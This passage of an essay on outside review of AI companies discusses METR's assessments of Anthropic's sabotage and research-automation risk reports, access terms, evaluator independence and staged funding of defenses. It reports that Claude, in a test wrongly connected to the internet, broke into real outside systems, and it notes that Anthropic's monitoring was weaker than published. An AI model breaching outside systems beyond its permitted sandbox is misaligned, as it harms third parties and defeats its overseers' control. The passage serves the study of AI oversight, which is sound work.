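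People who saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have accepted the same overall rating but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more with stronger models, because limited ability would no longer keep the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't alter any conclusions.

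METR's other reviews drew on more kinds of private evidence. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions.

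In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who read only the summary would be unlikely to notice this. METR also criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

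Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can also uncover problems before they read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

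### More access, less to show the public

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from the outside evaluator METR company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported the new terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people at the outside evaluator METR employee-level access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis").

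METR published two reviews in November that drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's views on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material. Because much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, readers have to trust METR's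 judgment as well as its honesty.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a payment in kind. Gyges's most practical objection is that Anthropic, unlike a bank dealing with its regulator, can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

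METR's reviews are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. It published the counting error, called the evidence inadequate and questioned whether the company had already crossed its own threshold. But in its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would write that if it were true, but one that feared losing access might write it too. A company could reduce this doubt by giving its evaluator a fixed-term contract that it can't cancel because of a bad review.

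### Cases where there is little to check

Many researchers will never get access like METR's. They can attack a commercial model from outside, as any customer can, but they usually can't see how its filters work or which traffic the filters cover. A funder can make access a condition of the grant. That works with university groups and small organizations, but a large AI company may not need the money.

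Funders can have conflicts of interest too. One that has already given a team $1 million may not want to learn that the team's defense doesn't work. A bad result is harder to hide if the funder lets someone else choose the testers and agrees, before the result is known, to publish it.

Early ideas are the hardest case, because there is no code to run and nothing to attack. The funder can still pin down the claim, and can ask applicants to write down in advance what result would convince them to give up. It can also pay in stages. If it gives the team $50,000 to build a prototype and runs the $10,000 of checks before paying the other $150,000, the expected spending avoided is

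0.5 × 0.8 × $150,000 = $60,000,

on the same assumptions as before and without false alarms. That is $20,000 less than if the defense had already existed. A purely theoretical project may never produce anything to attack, and its funder has to rely on people who can follow the argument.
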